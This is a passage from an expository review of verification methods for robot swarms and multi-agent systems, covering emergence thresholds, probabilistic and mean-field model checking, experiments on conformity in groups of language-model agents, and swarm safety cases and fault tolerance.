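Population protocols belong to the favourable case of identical agents that meet in pairs, but checking one can take an extremely long time. Esparza's *Population Protocols* (2021) explains that deciding whether a protocol computes a given predicate is essentially as hard as *reachability in Petri nets*. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens, and rules that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. For a protocol, each place is a state and each token is an agent. The reachability problem is to decide whether the rules can ever turn one arrangement of tokens into another. In the worst case, the time needed to solve it grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

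Researchers have found two ways around this. Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2018), in *Verification of Immediate Observation Population Protocols*, consider protocols in which agents only observe each other, so only one agent changes at each meeting. If one agent in a state can take a step, all the others in that state can take it too. This makes checking much simpler, and an algorithm can do it with at most exponential memory. However, these protocols can't decide a majority vote.

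*Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols* (Blondin, Esparza and colleagues, 2017) defines a class of protocols, WS³, that can compute everything population protocols can compute and includes the standard examples. Checking whether a protocol belongs to the class means checking whether certain linear equations and inequalities have whole-number solutions. This led to the first software that automatically proves, for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, that the agents will agree.

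Serial numbers can make protocols harder to check even when agents only observe each other. According to the 2026 paper by Blondin and colleagues, it is undecidable whether such agents always settle on an answer if they can recognise whose number comes directly after their own. The problem is decidable if they can only tell whose number is lower, though the proof of decidability is conditional.

### Emergence thresholds

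Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask whether a property holds for every sufficiently large swarm. They call a property φ emergent if there is a number t, the emergence threshold, such that φ holds for every swarm of t or more robots, whether or not it holds for smaller ones. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "emergent", since it also covers properties that hold at every size or that split into conditions on single robots.

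A guarantee can also fail once a swarm reaches a threshold size. If each robot has at least three neighbours, a swarm of up to seven robots must be connected. A swarm of eight or more can meet the same condition and still be split into separate groups.

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model, a robot reacts to which actions its neighbours take, but not to how many of them take each action. Suppose we add a robot that starts in the same place as another one and copies everything it does. The rest of the swarm behaves as before, so anything a small swarm can do, a larger one can do too. The method finds a size beyond which more robots add nothing that the formula could detect:

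1. Build an abstract model that tracks the few robots named in the formula individually. For all the others, record only which local states are occupied. "Some robots are resting and some are searching" then stands for swarms of every size.
2. List the runs of this model as a branching tree. Cut off a run once it has repeated a loop so often that the formula can't detect another repetition.
3. Count how many robots each remaining run requires, take the largest number, and add the robots named in the formula.

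For the third step, suppose all the robots start at rest. Some then go searching while others stay at rest, which takes at least two robots. Next, some searchers grab food and others head home while at least one robot is still resting. This takes at least two searchers and one resting robot, or three robots in total.

The result is a threshold for either φ or its negation. A model checker only has to check one swarm of that size to find out which. Whether φ holds or fails there, the same is true of every larger swarm. The method always gives a correct answer.

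The abstract model is finite but can be enormous. Three local states give seven possible sets of occupied states, while a hundred give about 10³⁰.

### The beta algorithm on 25 squares

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied their method to a simplified version of the beta algorithm, in which neighbours exchange lists of neighbours. The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps around, and each hears others on the eight squares around it and on its own. The property was

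for all robots v and u: K_v AF AG connected(v, u)

which means "every robot knows that it will eventually be connected to every other robot forever". The method gave a threshold of 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that a model checker would find the property false for 16 robots, though they don't report running one. If so, it's false for every larger swarm as well, and adding robots can never produce a permanently connected swarm. No number of simulations could have established that.

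The property is much stricter than the one used in Nembrini and Winfield's simulations, so this result need not contradict their finding that the beta algorithm kept swarms together. On every path, there must be a moment after which the swarm never breaks apart, even briefly. The model treats a random turn as a free choice, so a single endless run of bad luck refutes the property. For a large swarm, these runs include ones in which hundreds of robots happen to move as a few tight bunches.

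The values of β differ too. Nembrini and Winfield succeeded with β = 2, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio set β to 0. As Kouvaros and Lomuscio word the rule, a robot turns back if *fewer* than β neighbours still hear a lost robot, which can never happen when β is 0. If they meant "β or fewer", as in the original algorithm, a robot turns back only when none of its neighbours hears the lost one.

"Every size" also refers only to the number of robots. The floor stays at 25 squares, so robots in a large swarm have to share squares, which real robots can't do. A larger floor would need a new calculation.

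### Swarms that act at random

If bad runs are possible but very unlikely, a designer will want to know their probability. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano present a method that addresses this for goals with a time limit. It works because, in a large enough swarm, at least one robot will almost certainly take each possible action. If each of 50 robots takes an action with probability 0.1, the chance that nobody takes it is only about half a percent. In the method's abstract model, every possible action therefore occurs at every step. If the goal's probability in that model is above the required level, the method calculates how many robots the swarm needs for this assumption to be safe enough.

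They tested it on simulated ants that all start in one corner of a grid and have to visit every square. Each ant marks its square and moves to the neighbouring square with the fewest marks, choosing at random between ties. The time limit was the shortest in which an ant could reach and mark the farthest square. These are the thresholds:

| Required probability | 3 × 3 grid | 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
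| 25% | 16 ants | 70 ants |
| 50% | 20 ants | 85 ants |
| 75% | 26 ants | 105 ants |
| 95% | 38 ants | 145 ants |
| 99% | 51 ants | 183 ants |

For a 10 × 10 grid and a probability of 25%, the program showed within four seconds that a threshold exists but ran out of time before it could calculate one. The numbers in the table are also higher than necessary, because the calculation requires at least one ant to take each possible path.

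Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable. Lomuscio and Pirovano's later paper on counter abstraction gives a method that handles such goals but sometimes returns "FAIL" instead of an answer. Its abstract model records which states are occupied, but not how many robots are in each. When a robot leaves a state, the model allows both that it was the last one there and that others remain. The model therefore includes every run that a real swarm could have, along with some that no swarm could have. If a bad outcome has a probability of at most 10% in this model, the same limit applies to every larger swarm, but a higher probability in the model doesn't establish whether those swarms exceed 10%.

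For foraging robots, the model gave upper limits on the probability that the swarm delivers an item of food in time:

| Deliver in fewer than | Probability is at most |
|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.25 |
| 8 steps | 0.75 |
| 12 steps | 0.95 |
| 16 steps | 0.99 |

No swarm can do better than these limits, but they don't guarantee that any swarm will do well. The limits are less surprising than they sound, because a step in this model is one action by one robot, so a hundred robots get no more done in eight steps than two do.

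An upper limit on *failure*, on the other hand, is a guarantee. In another test, agents try to send messages over four radio channels while any number of other agents jam the channels. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The probability of failing to deliver six messages is at most 0.19 in 25 rounds and 0.0026 in 45. Assuming one attempt per round, always on a jammed channel, gives the same figures, so here the program confirmed a worst case that someone could have worked out by hand.

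A third test shows how a larger group can do worse. Robots move along a track and should stop in a target zone. Some have noisy position sensors, and when a sensor indicates that its robot has reached the zone, that robot signals those without sensors to stop. As more robots have sensors, it becomes more likely that at least one signals too early. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the probability that a robot without a sensor stops in the wrong place for up to seven robots with sensors, and it rose with each robot added. The abstract model gave an upper limit of 1, which is true of any probability, but they expect the actual probability to approach 1 as the number of robots with sensors grows.

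### Guards with neural networks

All these methods assume that somebody can write down the robots' rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends these methods to agents that perceive their situation through a neural network and choose their actions by ordinary rules.

They tested this on a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at all times. Each agent starts with 3 units of health and can have at most 4. Guarding reduces an agent's health by 2 units, and resting while another agent guards restores 1. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. An agent with no health dies. A small network with two hidden layers of four neurons each, trained in games with four agents, takes an agent's health as input and determines whether that agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

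Kouvaros and colleagues first checked whether *some* run keeps at least two agents alive. Two agents were enough for two steps. For three, four or five steps, the colony needed at least three, and the rules of the game explain why. Here is the agents' health if they take turns guarding, assuming that they volunteer whenever they have 3 units or more:

| Step | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
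| Start | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3: the guard dies | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | | 2, 2, 4, the same as step 2 |

A turn on guard uses as much energy as two rests restore, so a colony needs at least three agents to keep going. A larger colony can do anything a smaller one can, so three is an emergence threshold. The proof needed checks of only two and three agents, and the longest took just over two minutes. Direct checks of six agents reached the one-hour limit at four and five steps.

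They also checked whether *every* run keeps the agents alive. This property failed after one step, because the volunteers may all rest, and then every agent drops from 3 to 0. Adding agents doesn't help, since they may all rest too.

Adding agents adds possible runs, so as a group grows, it can only become easier for some run to succeed and harder for every run to succeed. Proving that some run succeeds shows only that the agents *could* reach the goal. To know that they will, the designer needs to prove that every run succeeds, or that success is highly probable. In this game, that would require adding a rule for choosing who guards.

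The network here has one input and eight hidden neurons, and the proofs cover at most five steps. Language-model agents are far more complicated. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers only two verification studies with several agents, and both treat the agents as a single-threaded system.

If a proof for every swarm size isn't possible, robots can check for danger while they operate. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot repeatedly calculates the region it could reach in the near future, broadcasts it, and compares it with the regions it receives from the others. With half a second for each round, the robots' computers could in theory handle up to 3,968 robots. This works for collisions because two robots' regions are enough to show whether those two might collide, but comparing pairs this way can't show whether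 the whole swarm has split into separate groups.

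## Can the behaviour of a large population be predicted from one member?

A large population can be easier to predict than a small one, because chance differences between its members mostly cancel out. If each of 20 robots has a 10% chance of finding food, anywhere from zero to five may well find it, or 0% to 25% of the swarm. Among 10,000 such robots, the share will almost always be between 9% and 11%.

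A *mean-field model* uses this. Its equations describe the fraction of the population in each state and leave out the details of who interacts with whom. (Mean-field reinforcement learning trains agents on the same fractions.) A designer can write the equations knowing only how one typical member responds to the rest. This makes the method attractive for language-model agents, because their responses can be measured even though their rules can't be written down.

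### From one robot to the swarm

March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, tested a mean-field model on Kilobots, robots about 3 cm wide that shuffle along on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages. The robots choose between two sites in roughly the way honeybees choose a nest. Each robot is either undecided or advertising one of the sites. It advertises the worse site for 7 time steps or the better one for 10, and then becomes undecided again. At each step, an undecided robot starts to advertise site j with probability

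pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

Here πⱼ is the robot's chance of discovering the site by itself, and fⱼ is the fraction of robots now advertising it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the robot relies on others.

To get from this rule to the swarm, we count the robots that start and stop advertising each site. Write f₀ for the undecided fraction and qⱼ for the number of steps for which a robot advertises site j. In each step, a fraction f₀pⱼ of the swarm starts and about one in qⱼ of the current advertisers stops:

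change in fⱼ = f₀pⱼ − fⱼ/qⱼ

The swarm settles where the two terms are equal. With λ = 0 and a 0.3 chance of discovering either site, this gives f₁ = 7 × 0.3 × f₀ = 2.1f₀ for the worse site and f₂ = 3f₀ for the better one. The three fractions add up to 1, so f₀ is 1/6.1, or about 16%. The same calculation for other values of λ gives the predictions in this table. March-Pons and colleagues call it a strong consensus when the better site has more than twice as many advertisers as the worse one.

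| Reliance on others (λ) | Predicted: undecided | Predicted: worse site | Predicted: better site | Predicted result | Result with 35 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 34% | 49% | Better site leads | Better site leads |
| 0.3 | 15% | 31% | 54% | Better site leads | Better site leads |
| 0.6 | 13% | 23% | 64% | Strong consensus | Strong consensus |
| 0.9 | 11% | 7% | 82% | Strong consensus | Strong consensus |

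The average fractions measured on the real robots were also close to the predictions. In a harder version, robots discovered the worse site twice as easily as the better one. At λ = 0.3, the equations predict a near tie, with 45% for the worse site and 40% for the better one, and in the experiments each site was equally likely to lead. At λ = 0.6, they predict 34% and 53%, short of a strong consensus, but the robots usually reached one. Each setting had five runs of 35 robots, so chance may explain that difference.

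### Why local robots behaved like a mixed crowd

It's surprising that the equations worked, because they assume that every robot has information about what the whole swarm is doing, while a Kilobot in these experiments received messages only from others within 7 cm. But the robots kept moving while they advertised, and an undecided robot collected messages for about eight seconds before it made a choice. March-Pons and colleagues calculated that messages have to reach about 6.5 cm for most of the swarm to form one communication network if the robots stand still. The required range drops to less than 4 cm if contacts add up over those eight seconds of movement.

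In simulations with stationary robots, small clusters could agree on the worse site and stay with it, which weakened consensus on the better one. In the same arena, the results came close to the equations' predictions only with about 30 or more robots, and very small groups failed to reach a strong consensus even at λ = 0.9. These groups were also sparser, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having few robots from that of having few contacts.

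A designer can improve mixing by making robots update their opinions less often. In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022), 100 Kilobots updated their opinions only every 30 seconds. Moving at about 1 cm per second, a robot could travel well beyond its 10 cm infrared range between updates, so it tended to hear from different robots each time.

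### When the approximation is exact, and when it misleads

*Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) gives the theorem behind the method. For any fixed period and any margin of error, however small, the chance that the real fractions differ from the equations' predictions by more than that margin during the period falls to zero as the number of agents grows. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so a swarm a hundred times larger has errors about a tenth as big.

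The theorem requires that an agent's chances depend only on the fractions. This isn't true when agents form clusters, and adding more agents doesn't help if the clusters remain. *Multiscale Modelling and Analysis of Collective Decision Making in Swarm Robotics* (Vigelius, Meyer and Pascoe, 2014) simulated 150 robots that find the majority colour by bumping into one another and remembering the colours they meet. It compared the simulation with a model that tracks only the overall share of red robots. The model predicted the time to a decision well when the initial split between colours was lopsided, but its prediction was about 25% too short when the split was even. It also predicted more wrong decisions than the simulated swarm made, partly because robots of the same colour form clusters that are hard to break up.

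The equations can also leave out an important part of the robots' routine. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) ran 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots. Their basic equations predicted only the general pattern. A second set included the time robots spend inspecting a site before they advertise it. Its predictions closely matched the simulated swarm, and the physical robots followed the same trends.

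Chance matters most when the swarm has two stable outcomes. One of the rules Zakir and colleagues tested is *cross-inhibition*, in which a robot that hears an opposing opinion becomes undecided instead of switching sides. Under this rule, a swarm can settle firmly on either option. The equations predict that a swarm starting from an even split will always settle on the better option, but a real swarm sometimes drifts toward the worse one at the start and stays there. This happened less often with 200 simulated robots than with 50. The approximate majority protocol has the same weakness. Mean-field equations predict that three A's always beat two B's, but B has a 31% chance of winning.

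So a mean-field model is a poor basis for claiming that something will never happen. It describes the typical run, and the theorem covers only a fixed period. Given enough time, a swarm of moderate size may jump from one stable outcome to the other.

### Checking temporal properties on the equations

Despite these limits, mean-field equations are useful for checking specifications because they don't get harder to solve as the swarm grows. A mean-field model needs one equation for each local state, whatever the size of the swarm, whereas the number of possible head counts grows with the swarm.

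Some properties concern the fractions themselves, such as "within 100 steps, more than half of the swarm advertises the better site". The equations have only one solution from a given starting point, so a program can compute it and check whether the property holds. The answer is yes or no, and it isn't reliable if the solution passes close to the threshold.

Checking a property of one member takes another step, because a single robot's path stays random however large the swarm is. In a very large population, one agent is affected by the fraction of agents in each state but hardly at all by any particular other agent. *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) therefore solves the equations for these fractions, models the agent as a small Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on the solution, and checks the property on that chain.

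In the Kilobot swarm at λ = 0.6, the better site's share settles at 0.644 (64% in the table). An undecided robot then starts to advertise that site with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.644, or about 0.51, and stays undecided with probability 0.24. The formula P≥0.6 [F≤2 advertises-better] means "with probability at least 60%, the robot advertises the better site within two steps". For an undecided robot, that probability is 0.51 + 0.24 × 0.51, or about 0.63, so the formula is true. Latella et al. (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, developed a version for systems like this one, in which time advances in steps.

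In *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017) use the probability that one agent satisfies such a property to estimate how many agents in the group do. If 1,000 undecided robots each had a 0.63 chance of success and acted independently, the expected number of successes would be 630, and the probability of at least 600 would be about 98%. But real members aren't fully independent, because a chance swing in the fractions affects all of them at once, so Bortolussi and colleagues use approximations that also estimate the size of these swings.

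This makes the method a good match for counting goals, though not for structural ones such as connectedness.

### Measuring how a language model responds

A *response function* gives the probability that one agent takes an action, given what it sees others do. The Kilobots' response function came from their program. Researchers usually have to infer people's response functions from messy observations. A language model is much easier to study, because a researcher can describe the same situation to it hundreds of times and count how often it gives each answer.

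De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia predicted group behaviour from the behaviour of a single agent, for groups choosing between two arbitrary options. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes the experiment. One agent at a time saw all the others' choices and chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group agreed. The estimated size limit for agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the test.

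Groups of language models can also develop conventions, such as a shared name for something, when agents meet in random pairs and no agent sees the whole group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reviews this work. Researchers have used mean-field theory to predict how a group's size affects the convention it reaches. However, the group's preference for one name over another is hard to deduce from agents tested in isolation, so the prediction has to start from how an agent responds to others.

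### Conformity against bias

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the experiment to options that matter to people. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels" to "cats" versus "dogs", mostly in groups of 50. All agents in a group ran on the same model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent received a shuffled list of the others' opinions and had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support.

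They describe the state of the group by a number m, the agents for the first opinion minus those for the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split is 0 and unanimity is 1 or −1. For almost all models and pairs, this curve fitted the probability that an agent picks the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. *Conformity*, β, is how strongly agents follow the majority. (It is unrelated to the β of the beta algorithm.) At β = 0 an agent picks at random, and at high values even a small majority nearly decides its choice. The *bias*, h, is a preference for the first opinion if positive and for the second if negative. A bias of 0.10 has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 0.10 for the first opinion.

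If we score the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1, an agent's average choice is P(m) − (1 − P(m)), which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group's opinion stops moving when the average new choice equals the present opinion:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an external field. If conformity is above 1 and the bias is small, the equation has two stable solutions, and one of them goes against the bias. De Marzo and colleagues give the limit:

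largest bias a group can stay stuck against = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a conformity of 1.5, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658. The limit is therefore 0.577 − 0.658/1.5, or about 0.14. A group can stay stuck against a bias of 0.10 but not against one of 0.20. Suppose 40 of 50 agents start on the side that the bias disfavours, so that m is −0.60:

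| | Bias of 0.10 | Bias of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average new choice at m = −0.60 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| Immediate effect | The majority grows | The majority shrinks |
| Stable group opinions | 0.91 and −0.75 | 0.94 only |
| Where the 50 agents settle | About 44 to 6 against the bias | About 48 to 2 in line with it |

With the bias of 0.10, the dividing line is at about −0.32. A group of 50 that starts with more than 33 agents against the bias tends to stay on that side, and one that starts with fewer tends to switch. Under the mean-field equation, a group stuck against the bias stays there forever. A real group would eventually escape through a run of unlikely choices, but that can take an extremely long time.

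### Testing the boundary

De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 opinion pairs at random for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents against the bias. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay stuck and for which they would recover. This is a real prediction because the fitted curve describes a single choice, whereas the test involved long sequences of choices by 50 agents.

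By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The commercial models were small, fast versions with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

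The same equation also predicts how many *stubborn* agents, which never change their opinion, are needed to switch a group to the opposite opinion. With conformity 1.5 and bias 0.10, the tipping point is about 0.19 stubborn agents for every ordinary one, so ten would be enough for a group of 50. The group would keep its new opinion even if the ten were then removed, because its members would conform to one another. In the experiments, the observed tipping points clustered around the predictions. In one case, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 others. For renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect, because the bias was too strong for a stuck state to exist.

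Rewording the prompt changed the fitted numbers but not the shape of the curve, so a pair near the boundary might get stuck under one wording and not another. The effect of group size is less clear. In three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while bias tended to fall. But Baumann and Starnini cite the earlier experiment with arbitrary options as showing that agents follow a majority less strongly in larger groups. Designers should therefore measure the response at the group size they will use.

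### What "misalignment" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group *collectively misaligned* if a large initial majority leaves it stuck on the opposite of the opinion it would normally settle on when opinions start evenly split. They compare this with individual misalignment, in which an AI model behaves contrary to what its developers intended, but they judge a group against its own behaviour from an even split.

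That definition of misalignment doesn't involve a human standard. In De Marzo and colleagues' main example, groups of Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They normally settled on self-identification, so settling on sex classification counted as misaligned, and the experiment would have worked the same way with the labels reversed. By the same definition, a group that normally prefers dogs is misaligned if it gets stuck on cats, while a group whose members all share a harmful bias and follow it is aligned. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents doesn't guarantee a safe group. The experiments do show that a group can hold a stable opinion against its members' bias, so tests of single agents are incomplete. How often this would lead to harm depends on whether the bias was good.

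Conformity can make a group more accurate. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a model from physics to agents that discuss questions over a network. On questions with a correct answer, agents with the right answer influenced others more than agents without it, and the groups became more accurate. The fitted model also predicted behaviour on new questions and new kinds of network.

### Two of ten contacts, or twenty of a hundred

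In the groups of De Marzo and colleagues, every agent sees all the others, but on a social network one agent may follow three accounts and another 150. Baumann and Starnini studied whether a single response function still works on such networks. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all using the small open model Mistral 7B. A few agents start by sharing a political post. Each time more of an agent's contacts share it, the agent learns how many of them support the post and decides whether to share it too. The resulting *cascade* ends when no more agents share the post.

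An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on both the fraction and the number of its contacts who had shared it. When two of its ten contacts had shared the post, the probability was at most 0.01. When twenty of a hundred had, which is the same fraction, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 30% of them (about 6) had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts did so at about 10% (about 15). Baumann and Starnini don't explain why the model responds this way, but predicting the population's behaviour requires only the measured probabilities.

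A well-connected agent also gets more opportunities to share, because it decides again after each new share. If it has a 10% chance of sharing at each of five exposures, the chance that it has shared by the end is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Baumann and Starnini combined the measured probabilities in this way for each number of contacts and used the results in mean-field equations for networks.

They then repeated the prediction with cruder responses, giving every agent the same curve. This table shows the results for a network in which most agents have three to five contacts and a few have very many. A cascade counts as global if it reaches at least half of the agents.

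| Basis of the result | Share of initial sharers needed for a global cascade |
|---|---|
| Full simulation with language models | 6% to 15%, depending on the post |
| Prediction: response measured for each number of contacts | 4% to 13% |
| Prediction: average over all numbers of contacts | 1% or less |
| Prediction: response of an agent with 155 contacts, applied by fraction | 0.5% or less |
| Prediction: the same response, applied by number | No global cascade, even at 30% |

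The average fails because it gives each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents have that number. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of this network but have 94% of the weight in the average, and they share most readily. Weighting each number of contacts by the proportion of agents that have it reduced the typical error but didn't remove it.

A fixed correction wouldn't work, because the error can go in either direction. On a sparse network, the averaged response overestimated how easily three of the posts would spread and underestimated it for a post supporting gun rights. An agent with three contacts shared that post with a probability of 0.82 after only one of them had, compared with 0.45 for the averaged response. With under 2% of the network sharing initially, the real cascade jumped to about 73%, which the averaged prediction missed.

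### How far the method reaches

The success of the detailed prediction is not very surprising, because these agents have no memory, answer yes or no, and see only the post and two numbers. A table with the probability of "yes" for every combination of these inputs therefore describes them completely, and Baumann and Starnini say that they expected the agreement. Their more useful result is that leaving out one of the two numbers can ruin the prediction.

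The experiments also used only one small model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks with few closed circles of friends. An agent with a memory could answer differently the second time it sees the same numbers. If agents have different personalities, each kind needs its own measurements, and if it matters who shared the post, there are more situations to measure. Covering up to 155 contacts already took about two million queries per post. For agents that write code or negotiate for hours, nobody could list all the situations in advance, let alone measure the response to each.

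## What do simulation, physical trials and faults reveal that proofs miss?

A proof about a swarm covers only what its model includes, and the model may leave out problems such as worn motors and lost messages. Engineers who want robots to work among people therefore combine proofs with simulations and physical trials in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

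Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for building a safety case for a swarm. They point out that existing robot standards cover individual machines but not hazards that arise from interaction. The process has six stages:

1. Describe the swarm and its surroundings, and list what could go wrong at the level of the whole swarm.
2. Turn these hazards into measurable requirements.
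3. Decide what information each robot will have, and which environments and faults the tests must include.
4. Design the rules for single robots and test the behaviour that results.
5. Verify each requirement with a method that suits it.
6. Install the rules on real robots and test them in realistic conditions.

Their example is a swarm that runs the cloakroom at a public event. One requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time. Another limits the increase in high-impact collisions when half of the robots have motor faults in half of their wheels. A probabilistic model suits the first requirement. The second is easier to check in simulation or on hardware, because the physics of a robot with faulty wheels is hard to model formally.

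### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tried out this combination of methods on a small version of the cloakroom. They call the approach *corroborative*, because each method serves as a check on the others. Five robots wander at random through an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers that hold people's belongings. They take the carriers to a deposit area along one wall. There is a fire exit in a far corner, and the swarm has to meet these requirements:

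- No robot may enter the red zone in front of the exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may be in the amber zone around it.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the deposit area, where "stationary" means not having moved for over ten seconds.

Only the amber rule is a collective goal here. The red rule can be tested on each robot separately. The last rule can too, because 10% of five robots is half a robot, so none may be stationary. In a swarm of 50, the same rule would allow up to four stationary robots and would be a counting goal.

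The study used two simulators. The simple one ran 1,000 trials and assumed that robots always recognise objects correctly. The detailed one ran ten trials, modelled friction, collisions and noise, and used the same code as the physical robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

Abeywickrama and colleagues used the simulation data to set the probabilities in a formal model. For each of 200 moments, they averaged over all trials to get the probability that a robot was searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off, or avoiding a collision during one of these activities. They sorted these probabilities into five levels and also recorded whether any robot was in the red or amber zone. They then checked about 55 properties with the model checker PRISM.

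The swarm broke the red rule in both versions of the model. A robot was in the red zone in 14 of the 200 steps with data from the simple simulator, a share of 0.07, and in 46 steps with data from the detailed one, a share of 0.23. Five trials with physical robots, tracked by cameras, confirmed that the swarm breaks the rule:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
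|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| Two or more robots in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The design is unsafe according to every method, but the methods differ on how unsafe it is. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were few detailed and physical trials. The cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds. If the simulator had shown an acceptably small amount of crowding in the amber zone, the fourfold difference could have led to a wrong decision.

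The formal model adds less independent support than it seems to. Its 46 steps match the 46 seconds in the detailed simulation because its data came from that simulation. PRISM searches every path through the model, but averaging the trials had already removed the unusual runs. The violation isn't surprising, because the robots' design gave them no information about where the exit was. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon.

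Formal modelling helped improve the design. The verification engineers noticed that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. PRISM also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding collisions than working, which could lead to a livelock. The model also broke the rule about stationary robots, but the physical trials covered only the fire exit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists extending corroborative checks beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

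### When a broken robot is worse than a missing one

Papers on swarms often call them robust because they contain many interchangeable robots. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in numbers*, observed that few researchers had backed this up with analysis or experiments. They went through the possible faults in a swarm that uses the beta algorithm to stay together while it moves to a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. For each fault, they asked what would happen if it affected one robot or a few:

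| Fault | Worst effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors fail, but the radio works | The robot can anchor the swarm |
| Radio fails | The robot wanders off |
| Collision sensors fail | The robot may hit obstacles or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor fails | Practically none |
| Control software fails | At worst, the robot can anchor the swarm |
| Everything fails | None: the robot becomes an obstacle |

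Pairing each fault with each of five swarm behaviours gives 30 combinations. Of these, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor one and six were serious. All six serious cases involve a robot that can't move away but still takes part in the swarm. Its neighbours keep hearing its radio and turn back when they are about to lose its signal. A completely dead robot is silent, so the others leave it behind.

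Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that the swarm was robust. But they also gave a simple formula for its reliability, the probability that it works:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

N is the number of robots, p₁ is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. The formula assumes that one anchor stops the swarm, but that complete failures stop it only if every robot fails. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability is 0.899 for one robot, peaks at 0.996 for three and drops to 0.905 for a hundred. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking such a small optimum too literally. They also noted that a moving swarm could sometimes pull free of an anchor in their simulations.

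*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) measured how long ten small robots took to move together to an infrared beacon. Each robot can detect whether the beacon's light is visible, but not which direction it comes from. Robots that see the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. The method needs at least five robots.

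They disabled robots on purpose and timed how long the rest took to get away, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot, only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots, only their motors dead | 1,279 s, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

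To predict what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield calculated the probability that enough robots keep working while the swarm is getting away from a failed one. If robots fail independently and run for M hours on average before failing, a robot still works after t hours with probability r = e^(−t/M). The probability that at least k of N robots still work is then

P = Σ (N choose i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

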